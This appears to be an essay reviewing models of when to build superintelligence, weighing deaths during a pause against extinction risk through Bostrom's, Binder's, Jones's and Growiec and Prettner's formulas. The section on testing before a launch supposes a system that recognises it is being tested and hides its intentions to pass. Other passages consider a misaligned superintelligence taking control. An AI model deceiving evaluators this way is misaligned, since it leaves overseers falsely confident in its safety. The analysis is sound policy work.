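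If tools like these halved the background risk, the best wait in the worked case would rise from 23 years to 30. It would also be 30 years if the tools had no effect and an aligned superintelligence could remove only half of the background risk, not all of it as Binder assumed. Such a limit seems plausible for nuclear war, because governments keep nuclear weapons out of fear of each other, and a superintelligent adviser could suggest a treaty but could not make them sign it.

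However, nobody can design a narrow tool to defend against an unforeseen danger, and Ord thinks such dangers are as likely to end in catastrophe as engineered pandemics. A general system might detect them. Narrow tools also protect people only if they are deployed, and Ord was surprised by how little Britain and the United States spent on preparing for future pandemics after Covid. Supporters of a pause who rely on this reply therefore have to call for the spending too.

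### Could AI make the other dangers worse first?

AI systems may be able to help attackers before they can protect everyone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that if AI systems skilled at hacking and virology became widespread, rogue groups could more easily cause a catastrophe. They also expect a race for superintelligence to upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. The attempt to build AI could therefore increase some of the background risks that AI might one day remove.

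The attack on Hugging Face made the danger to computer networks harder to dismiss. The evidence about biology is less direct. Ord thinks language models spread dangerous knowledge to more people, and that the chance of an attack grows with the number who could carry one out, even though very few would want to. Xing points out that a biological attack takes many steps and can fail at any of them, which is a reason to expect this risk to grow more slowly than the risk to computers.

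Faster science would bring new weapons as well as new medicines. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* presents a thought experiment in which the past century's discoveries are made in ten years. That decade would have produced penicillin, biological weapons and the atomic bomb, and governments would have had a tenth of the time to respond to each. Amodei's compressed century of biology could have the same problem, unless defences improve at least as fast as the means of attack.

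Estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel imply about a 5% chance that something other than AI kills more than a tenth of humanity this century, whether AI progresses rapidly or slowly. The figure is rough because it combines answers to separate questions, but it gives no sign that the experts expect rapid progress to make the other dangers much smaller by 2100.

The case for a pause depends partly on whether the added danger comes from existing models or future ones. If companies have yet to train models that could help someone make a virus, a pause stops them from doing so, and the danger is a reason to wait. If such models are already widely available, a pause leaves people exposed to them without the better defences that later systems might provide. If existing models have doubled the background risk from 0.1% to 0.2% a year, for example, the best wait in the worked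 case falls from 23 years to 16.

### What a misaligned system would protect

A superintelligence can make people safer from pandemics and war only if it is aligned. A misaligned one might prevent a nuclear war for its own reasons, but that would not help people it had killed or permanently deprived of control. The protection therefore has value only if AI goes well, which is why Binder's condition multiplies the background risk by 1 − *q*.

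This makes the objection much stronger for people who think AI is fairly safe. If the background risk is 0.1% a year and AI gets 10% safer each year, someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% should build almost immediately, and someone who puts it at 2% should wait seven years. Someone who agrees with Irving's 50% should wait about 39 years, and would need a background risk of 10% a year to justify building now.

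## The objection that people die while we wait

People would die during a pause even if no war or pandemic threatened humanity, and AI might have saved some of them. In 2023, soon after the first calls for a pause, a Twitter user asked supporters of the idea to think of patients who might not live until Christmas. The journalist Kelsey Piper thought the objection deserved full consideration, although she wanted AI companies to go much more slowly.

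Piper wrote that about 150,000 people die every day and that five million families a year lose a child under five. Tens of thousands of scientists work on medicine, and she expected AI that could do their work to add the equivalent of hundreds of millions of better scientists. A cure for cancer that might otherwise come in 2200 could then arrive within a few years. Her own grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought faster AI might be their best chance of living much longer. She still favoured delay, because the risk of an irreversible catastrophe seemed too high. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that setting medicine back by a decade would lead to a great many deaths, and he considers this a strong reason not to pause.

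### How many deaths a delay would cause

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a slightly higher figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. Only the deaths that AI would have prevented can be attributed to a pause. Suppose AI medicine, once fully developed, would prevent half of all deaths. A pause that delayed it by two years would then result in 62 million more deaths, and a ten-year delay would result in 310 million.

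Sceptics object that testing and distribution hold medicine back more than a lack of ideas does. Scientists designed the Covid vaccines very quickly, but testing and distributing them took much longer. This is a good reason to expect AI's benefits later than Piper did, but it doesn't make a delay less harmful. If a cure needs eight years of trials either way, a five-year pause still delays it by five years. The pause would do less harm if existing AI could find some of the cures in the meantime, if ordinary medicine was about to find them anyway, or if they never reached most patients. The last is quite possible, since many people already die of diseases that doctors know how to treat.

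Cutting the risk of extinction from 10% to 8% would save 160 million people on average. On a simple count of lives, that would justify a delay of about five years if AI medicine prevented half of all deaths, or two and a half years if it prevented all of them. This count ignores how long each person would have lived, which Bostrom tries to include.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Some opponents of AI development compare it to Russian roulette, which is foolish to play because a healthy person who refuses is perfectly safe. Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease who has perhaps a few months to live. The patient's chance of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up. A bypass operation might kill the patient at once or give them many more years in better health. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon,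 at the risk of dying first.

Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because everyone now alive will die of something. He is right that refusing to build superintelligence doesn't keep people safe the way refusing to play Russian roulette does.

But his patient is much closer to death than most people are. A 30-year-old with a condition that would probably kill them in their seventies would have time to wait several years for a better surgeon. The patient also agrees to the operation and risks only their own life, whereas a launch would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused and future generations.

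### Build now or never

Bostrom takes the person-affecting view in this paper, so he counts only people alive now. He doesn't claim that this view is correct, but he thinks its implications are worth knowing.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. World life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence. He also assumes that superintelligence would end ageing if it goes well. Everyone would then have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, and could expect to live about another 1,400 years.

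Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching gives an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives 40. Launching is better when

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

At a risk of exactly 97%, the average person could expect to live 42 more years, two more than without superintelligence. Immediate death would be very likely, but anyone who survived would live long enough to raise the average.

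Readers who commented on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* attacked several of the assumptions behind the 97%. One called the 1,400 years arbitrary. Another objected that perhaps only billionaires would get them. A third pointed out that death isn't the worst possible outcome, since an AI that was badly aligned, or that served only a few powerful people, might leave people in permanent servitude. Bostrom's model counts a catastrophe as zero years of life, never as a negative value. The table shows how much each assumption matters. Bostrom gives the results for 1,400 and 60 years, and the others follow from the same arithmetic.

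| What happens if people build superintelligence | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| Success gives everyone 1,400 more years | 97% |
| Success gives everyone 120 more years | 67% |
| Success gives everyone 60 more years | 33% |
| Success gives one person in ten 1,400 more years and the rest 40 | 77% |
| Success gives one person in a hundred 1,400 more years and the rest 40 | 25% |
| Success gives everyone 1,400 good years, and failure is as bad as that is good | 49% |

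The 150-year lifespan that Amodei predicts would give the average person about 120 more years. Even this much more modest gain would justify a very large risk if the only alternative were never to build AI. This conclusion is much less secure if only a few people benefit.

Many readers took the 97% as advice. Bostrom replied that it would be "highly misleading" to say the model shows such a risk to be acceptable. The model shows only that life expectancy would go up, and it leaves out other things that matter, which is why he goes on to more complicated models. The reply is fair, but he invited the misreading. He concludes in the paper's abstract that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", and a reader could easily miss how much this depends on the qualifications.

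### Footnote 21

In the simple model, either everyone dies or nobody does. Bostrom adds in footnote 21 that the probability of doom could more generally stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A 50% chance of killing everyone would then count as the same risk as the certain death of half of humanity.

One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* used this to construct another offer. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% a life of 1,400 years. The average is again 42 years, so accepting is better under the model. About 7.8 billion people would die so that 240 million could live much longer, and hardly anyone would think that was right. The reader added that this offer is better than Bostrom's gamble for anyone who cares at all about the future, because the survivors could have children.

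Bostrom replied that people may have reasons to treat a lottery that kills part of the population differently from allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences match. He also pointed out that the lottery would leave some people with vastly more life than others, which matters to anyone who cares about equal outcomes. Both are reasonable points, but his model includes neither fairness nor the difference between killing and letting something happen. The example shows that people can't decide whether to accept a risk just by checking whether average life expectancy goes up, though it doesn't show a mistake in his arithmetic.

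In the paper's conclusion, Bostrom goes further and suggests that the highest tolerable probability of *misalignment* could be as high as 100%, because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. If it would kill half of humanity on average, for example, the expected share of deaths could never exceed 50%, well below 97%. This argument works only if the survivors would also get their 1,400 years and would want them, but a misaligned system might give them neither a cure for ageing nor a life worth extending.

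### How long to wait

Few people who want a pause want it to last forever, so the comparison between now and never leaves out the option they prefer. Bostrom then models how many years to wait while safety research reduces the risk.

Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the risk if people launch today, and let *g* be the fraction by which it falls each year. It is easier to work with a continuous rate, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), which makes the risk after *t* years *p* = *p*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>. Before the launch, everyone has the same yearly chance of dying, *m*<sub>0</sub> = 1/40, or 2.5%. After a successful launch, this falls to *m*<sub>1</sub> = 1/1,400. The average number of years a person can expect is then

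*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + *e*<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>)/*m*<sub>1</sub>.

The first term is the time people live during the wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years.

To find the best time, consider what one more year of waiting does for someone who is still alive. It gives them about one more year of ordinary life. It lowers the risk from AI by about *rp*, which is worth *rp*/*m*<sub>1</sub> years. It also brings a chance *m*<sub>0</sub> of dying before the launch, which loses them 1,400 years in the 1 − *p* of cases where the launch would have gone well. The gains and losses are equal when

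1 + *rp*/*m*<sub>1</sub> = *m*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*)/*m*<sub>1</sub>.

Multiplying by *m*<sub>1</sub> and solving for *p* gives the risk at which to launch:

*p* = (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*).

Since *p* is also *p*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>, the best wait is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)].

If the risk is already below the launch threshold, the formula gives zero or a negative number, and people should launch at once.

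Suppose the risk falls by 10% a year, so that *r* is about 0.105. The threshold is then 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6%. Someone who puts today's risk at 5% should launch immediately. Someone who starts at 20% should wait about eight months for the risk to fall to 18.6%, and someone who starts at 50% should wait a little over nine years. If safety research achieves nothing, *r* is zero and the threshold is 97%, the same as in the choice between now and never.

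| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table gives 14.3 years where this one has 31. A reader who recalculated it found the slip, and the formula confirms the correction.)

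Waits are longest when the starting risk is very high and research makes slow but steady progress. Fast research is soon finished, while most people now alive would die before very slow research made much difference.

Binder's rule for when to build has almost the same form as Bostrom's, but Binder counts only the chance that something other than AI destroys humanity, which was 0.1% a year in the worked example. Bostrom counts the chance that a particular person dies, which is 25 times as high. If the starting risk from AI is 10% and falls by about 10% a year, Binder's rule recommends waiting 23 years and Bostrom's recommends launching now. The assumptions about AI risk are the same in both cases, so the recommendations differ only because the two rules include different risks of waiting.

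One reader feared that people who repeated Bostrom's calculation every year would keep putting off the launch. They wouldn't if safety research was working, because the risk would fall towards the fixed threshold of 18.6% and the recommended wait would get shorter each time.

### Two numbers that matter

Once the life that success would bring is very long, making it longer hardly changes the best launch date, because nearly all that matters is the chance of living to receive it. The reader who objected to the 1,400 years thought that a million or a billion would favor an immediate launch in all but the extreme cases. But under the formula, even if success made people immortal, someone who starts from a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year should wait 9.1 years instead of 9.4.

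Assuming shorter lives makes much more difference. With 120 more years of life instead of 1,400, the wait from a starting risk of 20% rises from eight months to about four years. With 60, it is almost 11 years. Bostrom replied that he had chosen 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. That choice is harmless if the true number is larger, but the case for hurrying is weaker if AI cures many diseases without stopping ageing.

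The death rate before the launch is more open to criticism. To get an average remaining lifespan of 40 years, Bostrom assumes that everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year. But about 62 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, a rate of about 0.8%. Most people live through several fairly safe decades and die in old age, rather than facing the same risk every year. About 22% of the people in the model would die during a ten-year pause, compared with roughly 8% of real people.

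The model therefore makes short pauses look about three times as deadly as they would be. If the death rate is 0.8% and the risk from AI falls by 10% a year, the launch threshold drops from 18.6% to about 6.4%. If the risk starts at 20%, the wait should then be about 11 years instead of eight months, and if it starts at 10%, the wait should be about four years instead of none. These waits are slightly too long, because the death rate among people now alive would rise as they got older. Still, the correction turns several of Bostrom's immediate launches into pauses of several years, even if only people now alive are counted.

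Waiting past the best launch date also lowers life expectancy less than one might expect. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculated how long people could wait if they gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a 20% starting risk, they could wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, but the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%.

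### What extra years are worth

In the calculations so far, a year of life in the year 3000 counts as much as a year now. Bostrom also considers people who care less about the distant future. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, most of the 1,400 years are worth very little. The highest risk worth taking in the choice between now and never then drops from 97% to 44%, and waiting longer is generally better.

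He then supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life today. Under this assumption, waiting postpones a better life as well as a longer one, so people should launch sooner. If the improvement is big enough, impatience also favors launching sooner, reversing its earlier effect, because impatient people don't want to wait for the better life to begin.

But a better quality of life afterwards can shorten the wait only so much. With the 3% discount and a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, a person should wait more than three years even if life afterwards would be infinitely good. This is because a better future increases both what people lose by waiting and what they would lose in a catastrophe.

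People may also value extra years less when they already have many. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom represents this by raising the total number of years, adjusted for quality and discounting, to the power of 0.74, a typical value in health economics research. Doubling someone's years then makes their life only about 1.67 times as valuable, so they refuse the coin flip.

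They would accept the bet if the chance of dying were below about 40%, though, and many people would call that reckless. The 0.74 figure comes from research on choices about ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether it also describes how people feel about living for centuries.

The table adds these considerations one at a time, for a risk that falls by 10% a year.

| What people care about | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
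|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Also discount the future by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also expect life to be twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also value extra years less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The differences are smaller than the dispute about each assumption might suggest. In the last case, however, someone who starts at 50% launches when there is still a 20.6% chance of killing everyone. That is slightly worse than the chance of dying in one round of Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, even though this person is risk-averse by the model's standard.

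### Other routes to a longer life

Several readers objected that humanity, unlike Bostrom's patient, has more than one possible cure, and that Bostrom should have estimated how likely medicine is to defeat ageing without superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares, who deal with ageing in a footnote, also hope for other medical advances.

Bostrom agrees that such advances would change the answer. In his example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. They might then sensibly wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most of them would still be alive. Their risk of dying during that wait would be about the same as the risk of dying during a wait of less than ten years today.

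Even if medicine only halved the death rate in his formula, someone who started from a 20% risk that fell by 10% a year should wait six and a half years instead of eight months. Supporters of a pause therefore have a strong reason to fund ageing research, which would save lives during the pause and make a longer one easier to justify.

But Bostrom doesn't expect a breakthrough soon. Research on ageing has been slow, and new treatments need long trials before they can reach most of the world. He thinks AI just short of superintelligence is more likely to raise the death rate than to lower it, for example by helping people make biological weapons. These are reasonable doubts, but he models only what would happen if a breakthrough came, without saying how likely one is. The readers are right that a complete comparison would include that probability.

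One reader argued that preserving brains, or whole bodies at very low temperatures, is a far better bet than a dangerous AI launch. If preservation fails, the person who chose it is no worse off than other dead people, and nobody else dies. Bostrom replied that current methods have a fair chance of already preserving enough for a later revival, and that better methods would be a good reason to wait longer. But hardly anyone signs up, and he thinks the social obstacles are formidable. So preservation could give a dying person a reason to support a pause, but at present it would help almost none of the people who died during one.

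### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the models above, a year of safety research is equally useful whenever it comes. Bostrom thinks researchers would learn much faster once they had the actual system to study. They could watch how it behaved under controlled conditions, change it, and use it to help with their work. He calls this faster progress a "safety windfall" and expects it to fade as they solve the easier problems.

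He therefore divides the time before a launch into the years until the system exists and a deliberate pause afterwards. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. A starting risk of 20% falls to about 14% after 0.3 years and 10.5% after 1.3 years, but another five years would lower it only to about 8%. With the discounting and preferences described above, the best pause lasts 1.3 years if the starting risk is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%.

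The best pause would be shorter in a more dangerous world. If the death rate doubled once the system existed, the best pause starting from 20% would last less than seven months.

Bostrom also lets people choose how quickly to build the system. Suppose it is ten years away and safety research reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. If the risk starts at 20%, the best choice in the model is to build the system immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years before launching it. The launch would come 8.7 years ahead of schedule. This is what he means by "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

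The advice depends on people actually slowing down at the end, as these three paths show:

| Path | Time until launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Take ten years, then pause for 3.6 months | 10.3 years | 8.3% |
| Hurry, then pause for 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 10.5% |
| Hurry, then launch without a pause | None | 20% |

Hurrying and then pausing is almost as safe as taking ten years, and many fewer people die in the meantime. But if competition prevents the pause, the risk more than doubles. Bostrom says the leading company is a few months ahead. No company could therefore pause for 1.3 years without losing its lead, unless its rivals paused too.

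The rates of progress are also his own guesses. If the windfall is small, there is less reason to hurry towards it. The most dangerous time in developing superintelligence might be just after it exists, and if the system is dangerous even while researchers study it, the pause may come too late.

### Testing before a launch

In Bostrom's last model, people learn how dangerous a system is by testing it. They begin with seven possible risk levels, from 1% to 99%, and consider them equally likely. They run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. After each result, they update their estimate and decide whether to launch or continue the safety work.

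The tests can identify a terrible system, but they are poor at telling a 10% risk from a 20% risk, because systems at either level usually pass. In the scenario with the 1.3-year pause, people who have no tests and don't know the starting risk should wait 3.9 years and launch at an average risk of 22.9%. With tests, they wait about five years on average, but the average risk at launch falls to 20.6%. The average wait is 1.4 years if the system started with a 1% risk and almost nine years if it started at 99%.

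In another scenario, tests shorten the average wait before launch from 6.3 years to 4.2 but raise the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are still better off by the model's standard, because they no longer spend years improving systems that were probably safe enough.

The model assumes that dangerous systems tend to fail tests. A system that understood it was being tested and hid its intentions might pass every time, and each pass would make people more confident even though it was no evidence of safety. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. He concludes that people should plan how to respond to evidence instead of fixing a launch date in advance, as the theory of option value also recommends.

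Bostrom writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Nobody can simply choose the date of superintelligence, and he lists many ways an attempt to pause could go wrong. In a note to readers, he advises against fixating on the exact numbers. One reader predicted that people would ignore these warnings and remember only the surgery and harbour metaphors and a vague sense that faster is better. Bostrom replied that this was plausible.

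## Whose losses count and how much risk is worth taking

Bostrom's launch dates depend on his choice to count only people alive today. In 2003 he counted everyone who might ever live, and concluded that safety matters far more than speed. The two answers differ because of whose losses he included, not because of any new fact about AI. People who agree about the dangers of AI can likewise disagree about a pause because they count different people's losses.

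### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts with what looks like an argument for hurrying. It assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If people could settle it and each star supported ten billion of them, it would have room for 10<sup>23</sup> people. Every second of delay would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives, and bringing the settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity.

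The conclusion reverses once Bostrom includes the risk of never getting there. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts one billion years, ten million years is 1% of it. Making that future one percentage point more likely is then worth as much as starting it ten million years sooner. Since the future could last longer than that, Bostrom says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. A ten-year pause would use up a hundred-millionth of a billion-year future, so on this view it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

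Deaths during a pause hardly affect this calculation. The main limit on waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. Binder counted only that danger, and his worked example gave a recommended wait of 23 years rather than ten million.

Giving future lives even a very small weight can change whether a pause seems justified. Suppose a ten-year pause leads to 310 million deaths but cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 8%, which saves 160 million people now alive on average. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live on Earth. The same cut in risk would save 200 trillion of them on average. Anyone who gives a future life a millionth of the weight of a present one would count these as 200 million present lives, bringing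 the total saved to 360 million, and should support the pause.

The person-affecting view considers only existing people, so those 200 trillion lives do not count. In 2003 Bostrom put the harm of extinction on this view at about 40 lost years for each of the six billion people then alive, a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease. He added that some of them might live long enough to benefit from settling space, and thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below 1%. For that to happen, the transition would have to be both safe and fast. Someone who holds this view therefore has to weigh the risk that people die in a catastrophe against the risk that they die of old age before the transition, as Bostrom did in his 2026 formula.

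A pause would change people's jobs, meetings and plans, and therefore which children they had. Almost everyone born in 2080 would exist only if we paused or only if we didn't, so the person-affecting view gives almost no weight even to them. Many people will find that hard to accept, even if they don't think humanity has a duty to fill the galaxies.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom's 2026 paper, accuses Bostrom of publishing the case for haste first and leaving future generations for later work. Bostrom states this limit openly, and *Astronomical Waste* already covers much of what the 2026 paper leaves out. Häggström's better objection is that many living people, including him, care what happens after their death. Bostrom considers how much existing people care about each other, but not how much they care about later generations. A grandmother who would give up some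 years of her life so that her family could continue has a reason to wait, even in a calculation that counts only the living.

Yet in his 2025 paper Häggström calls the argument from future lives an impractical detour. He sees no need to discuss people a million years from now when AI might kill everyone by 2030. Leaving out future generations may be good campaigning, but it makes the deaths during a pause matter a great deal, and advocates of waiting then have to show that the pause would prevent more deaths than it caused.

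### A future without humans

*Astronomical Waste* is easiest to apply to a disaster that leaves nobody behind, such as an asteroid strike. Matthew Barnett objects that a misaligned superintelligence might kill all humans and then build a flourishing civilization of its own. A strict utilitarian adds up well-being regardless of species, so the lives of those AI systems would count if they had experiences or preferences that mattered. Barnett thinks many people who offer a utilitarian argument for delay are really relying on a preference for the human species. He doesn't rule out a utilitarian argument, but it would need a further premise, for example that the AI systems would not be conscious or that they would create a great deal of suffering.

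The objection works only if the AI civilization would be about as good as a human one. If it would be worth 90% as much, preventing a takeover would save only a tenth of the value that Bostrom had in mind, and reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of one million years instead of ten million. At 99%, the same reduction would still justify a delay of 100,000 years. Barnett therefore needs more than the claim that AI lives might have some value. He argues that nobody has good evidence about which civilization would be better, so utilitarians should suspend judgement about the far future and look at the effects on people alive now.

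Some of Barnett's critics think we have good reason to expect an AI civilization to be worse than a human one. Children share their parents' genes and much of their culture, so each generation passes on most of what it cares about, whereas a misaligned AI system might care about none of it. Barnett replies that people disagree about values too, and that every generation dies and leaves the world to others. But people who disagree about politics or religion still mostly agree that pain is bad and friendship is good, and a system that had just killed eight billion people would be unlikely to share those values.

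Others doubt that the AIs in such a civilization would be conscious. Soares expects a takeover to leave a universe with little or no conscious experience. Barnett points out that several leading theories of consciousness imply that advanced AI could be conscious. Since nobody knows, there is option value in keeping humans in control. If people later learn that AI systems are conscious and would make good use of the future, they can share it with those systems, but they could not regain control after a takeover. Barnett worries that people who had used the delay to make AI serve human interests would never agree to share. That could happen, though later generations could still change their minds.

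Another reply is that beings who don't exist have no preferences, so never creating them wrongs nobody, while most living people want humanity to continue. This answers Barnett, but anyone who makes it must also give up the argument of *Astronomical Waste*, because unborn humans have no preferences either. The case for waiting would then rest on what living people want, including what they want for the future.

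Barnett doubts that most people care very much about the human species. He imagines a choice between two futures. In one, everyone lives for 100 years in a utopia, dies painlessly and leaves the world to intelligent aliens. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and a painful death, and new humans replace them. He expects most people to choose the aliens. They probably would, but the two futures differ both in how well people live and in who comes next. If everyone had the same hundred good years in both, most people would presumably want humans to come next. This suggests that they do care about humanity's survival, though there are limits to what they would sacrifice for it.

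Barnett thinks a pause is often a mistake if only living people count. In his example, AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone, and a ten-year pause halves that risk. The pause would save 1% of people on average, but about 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die during it. He assumes that AI medicine would have saved all of them. One of his critics agreed that a pause would be wrong if future lives had no value and each year of waiting cut the risk by less than about one percentage point. The critic expected a larger cut, so this part of their disagreement is about safety research rather than ethics.

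### How much risk is wealth worth?

Even people who count the same lives can differ about how much danger they would accept for a higher standard of living. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) uses a simple model to study this choice. AI makes everyone's consumption of goods and services grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it brings a 1% chance of human extinction. A planner acting for everybody decides how many years to run the AI before switching it off for good. Jones made up the 1% and chose a very high growth rate to avoid understating AI's benefits.

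Average consumption in the United States is about $40,000 a year, and economists typically value a year of an American's life at about $250,000, about six times as much. One more year of AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of losing lives worth six times consumption. The average loss is 6% of consumption, so the planner should go ahead. If the danger were 2% a year, the average loss would be 12%, and the planner should never switch the AI on.

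As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them, so they would pay more of their income to stay alive. The planner stops the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the 1% risk then costs as much as the extra growth brings. In general, the planner stops when

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk.

How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with a number, *γ* (gamma), which also measures risk aversion in these models. If *c* is consumption and today's American average is 1, Jones's formulas are:

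| *γ* | Utility, or how good a year of life is | Value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln *c* | 6 + ln *c* |
| 2 | 7 − 1/*c* | 7*c* − 1 |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2*c*<sup>2</sup>) | 6.5*c*<sup>2</sup> − 0.5 |

All of these equal 6 today. With *γ* = 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so there is no upper limit. With *γ* = 2, utility can never rise above 7, so even infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is now. The right-hand column still keeps rising because people who gain so little from extra consumption would give up a lot of it to stay alive. The planner stops when that column reaches 10, which takes a 57% rise in consumption if *γ* is 2 but a 55-fold rise if *γ* is 1.

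| *γ* | Time the planner runs the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

The planner with logarithmic utility accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction if the danger is 1% a year, but no risk at all if it is 2%. Nobody knows the danger of AI that precisely, so a government cannot use the model to decide how much risk to take. The model is more useful for showing that two planners who agree about the danger and the growth can accept very different risks.

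### Extra money and extra years

Jones found that planners with a *γ* of 2 or more, who are otherwise cautious, accept much greater risks if AI also helps people live longer. This is because people who already have plenty gain little from consuming more but a lot from living longer.

The next table applies Jones's utility formulas to a choice between living as people do today and taking a gamble on AI, which either kills everyone at once or gives them the improvement in the left-hand column. Each figure is the highest chance of extinction worth accepting if a year in the future counts as much as a year now.

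| What success brings | *γ* = 1 | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the consumption | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 35 times the consumption | 37% | 14% | 8% |
| Unlimited consumption | Anything below 100% | 14% | 8% |
| Twice the remaining years of life | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 35 times the remaining years of life | 97% | 97% | 97% |

The last row is Bostrom's choice between 40 more years and 1,400. His 97% is so much higher than the figures for wealth because, in his simplest model, the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the first. Extra years may lose value too, but probably more slowly than extra dollars. If they lose value at the rate used in his later models, the 97% falls only to 93%.

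This affects how much risk the benefits that Amodei promises would justify. A planner with a *γ* of 2 or 3 should refuse a 15% risk if AI would make people in rich countries 35 times richer but no healthier, but might accept it if AI would cure ageing.

Discounting future years reduces the value of living longer. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an online summary and extension of Jones's paper, describes a test in which AI halves a yearly death rate of 1%, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100. If consumption stays the same and people value each year about 1% less than the one before, the longer life is worth a third more than the shorter one. The highest acceptable risk is then 25%, compared with 50% without discounting. That is still well above the 14% that the planner with a *γ* of 2 would accept for unlimited wealth.

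Jones finds that longer lives can justify large risks even when the planner cares a lot about future generations, because those generations would live longer too. But in this version of his model, the planner must either use AI permanently or never use it. If people could build it later, future generations would still live longer, and only people who died before it was built would miss out.

The online extension adds a six-month pause, but only for an AI that raises growth. The pause cuts the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, and the economy grows by 2% a year without AI. Of the cases tried, the pause helps only when the value of extra consumption falls slowly and either the planner cares a lot about the future or the pause produces the larger cut in risk. At best, it raises the value of the future by about 3.3%. In the other cases it does more harm than good, because six months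 of research reduces the risk so little.

### Must AI be almost completely safe?

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a stricter conclusion than Jones. In their main comparison, AI takes control of the economy and either kills everyone at once or serves human interests perfectly. In the good case, the economy grows by between 5% and 40% a year for ever. Without an AI takeover it grows by 1.75%. With 30% growth, and a planner who discounts the future by 3% a year, the highest acceptable risk is about 45% if *γ* is 1, 0.28% if it is 1.5 and 0.001% if it is 2. (They describe the middle figure in one place as 0.0028%, but their own table gives the fraction 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

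Growiec and Prettner prefer values of *γ* above 1 because most studies of people's behaviour find values in that range. Their planner then rejects AI unless it is almost completely safe. With logarithmic utility (*γ* = 1), however, the planner would accept a nearly 50% chance of extinction, so the strict conclusion depends on choosing a *γ* above 1.

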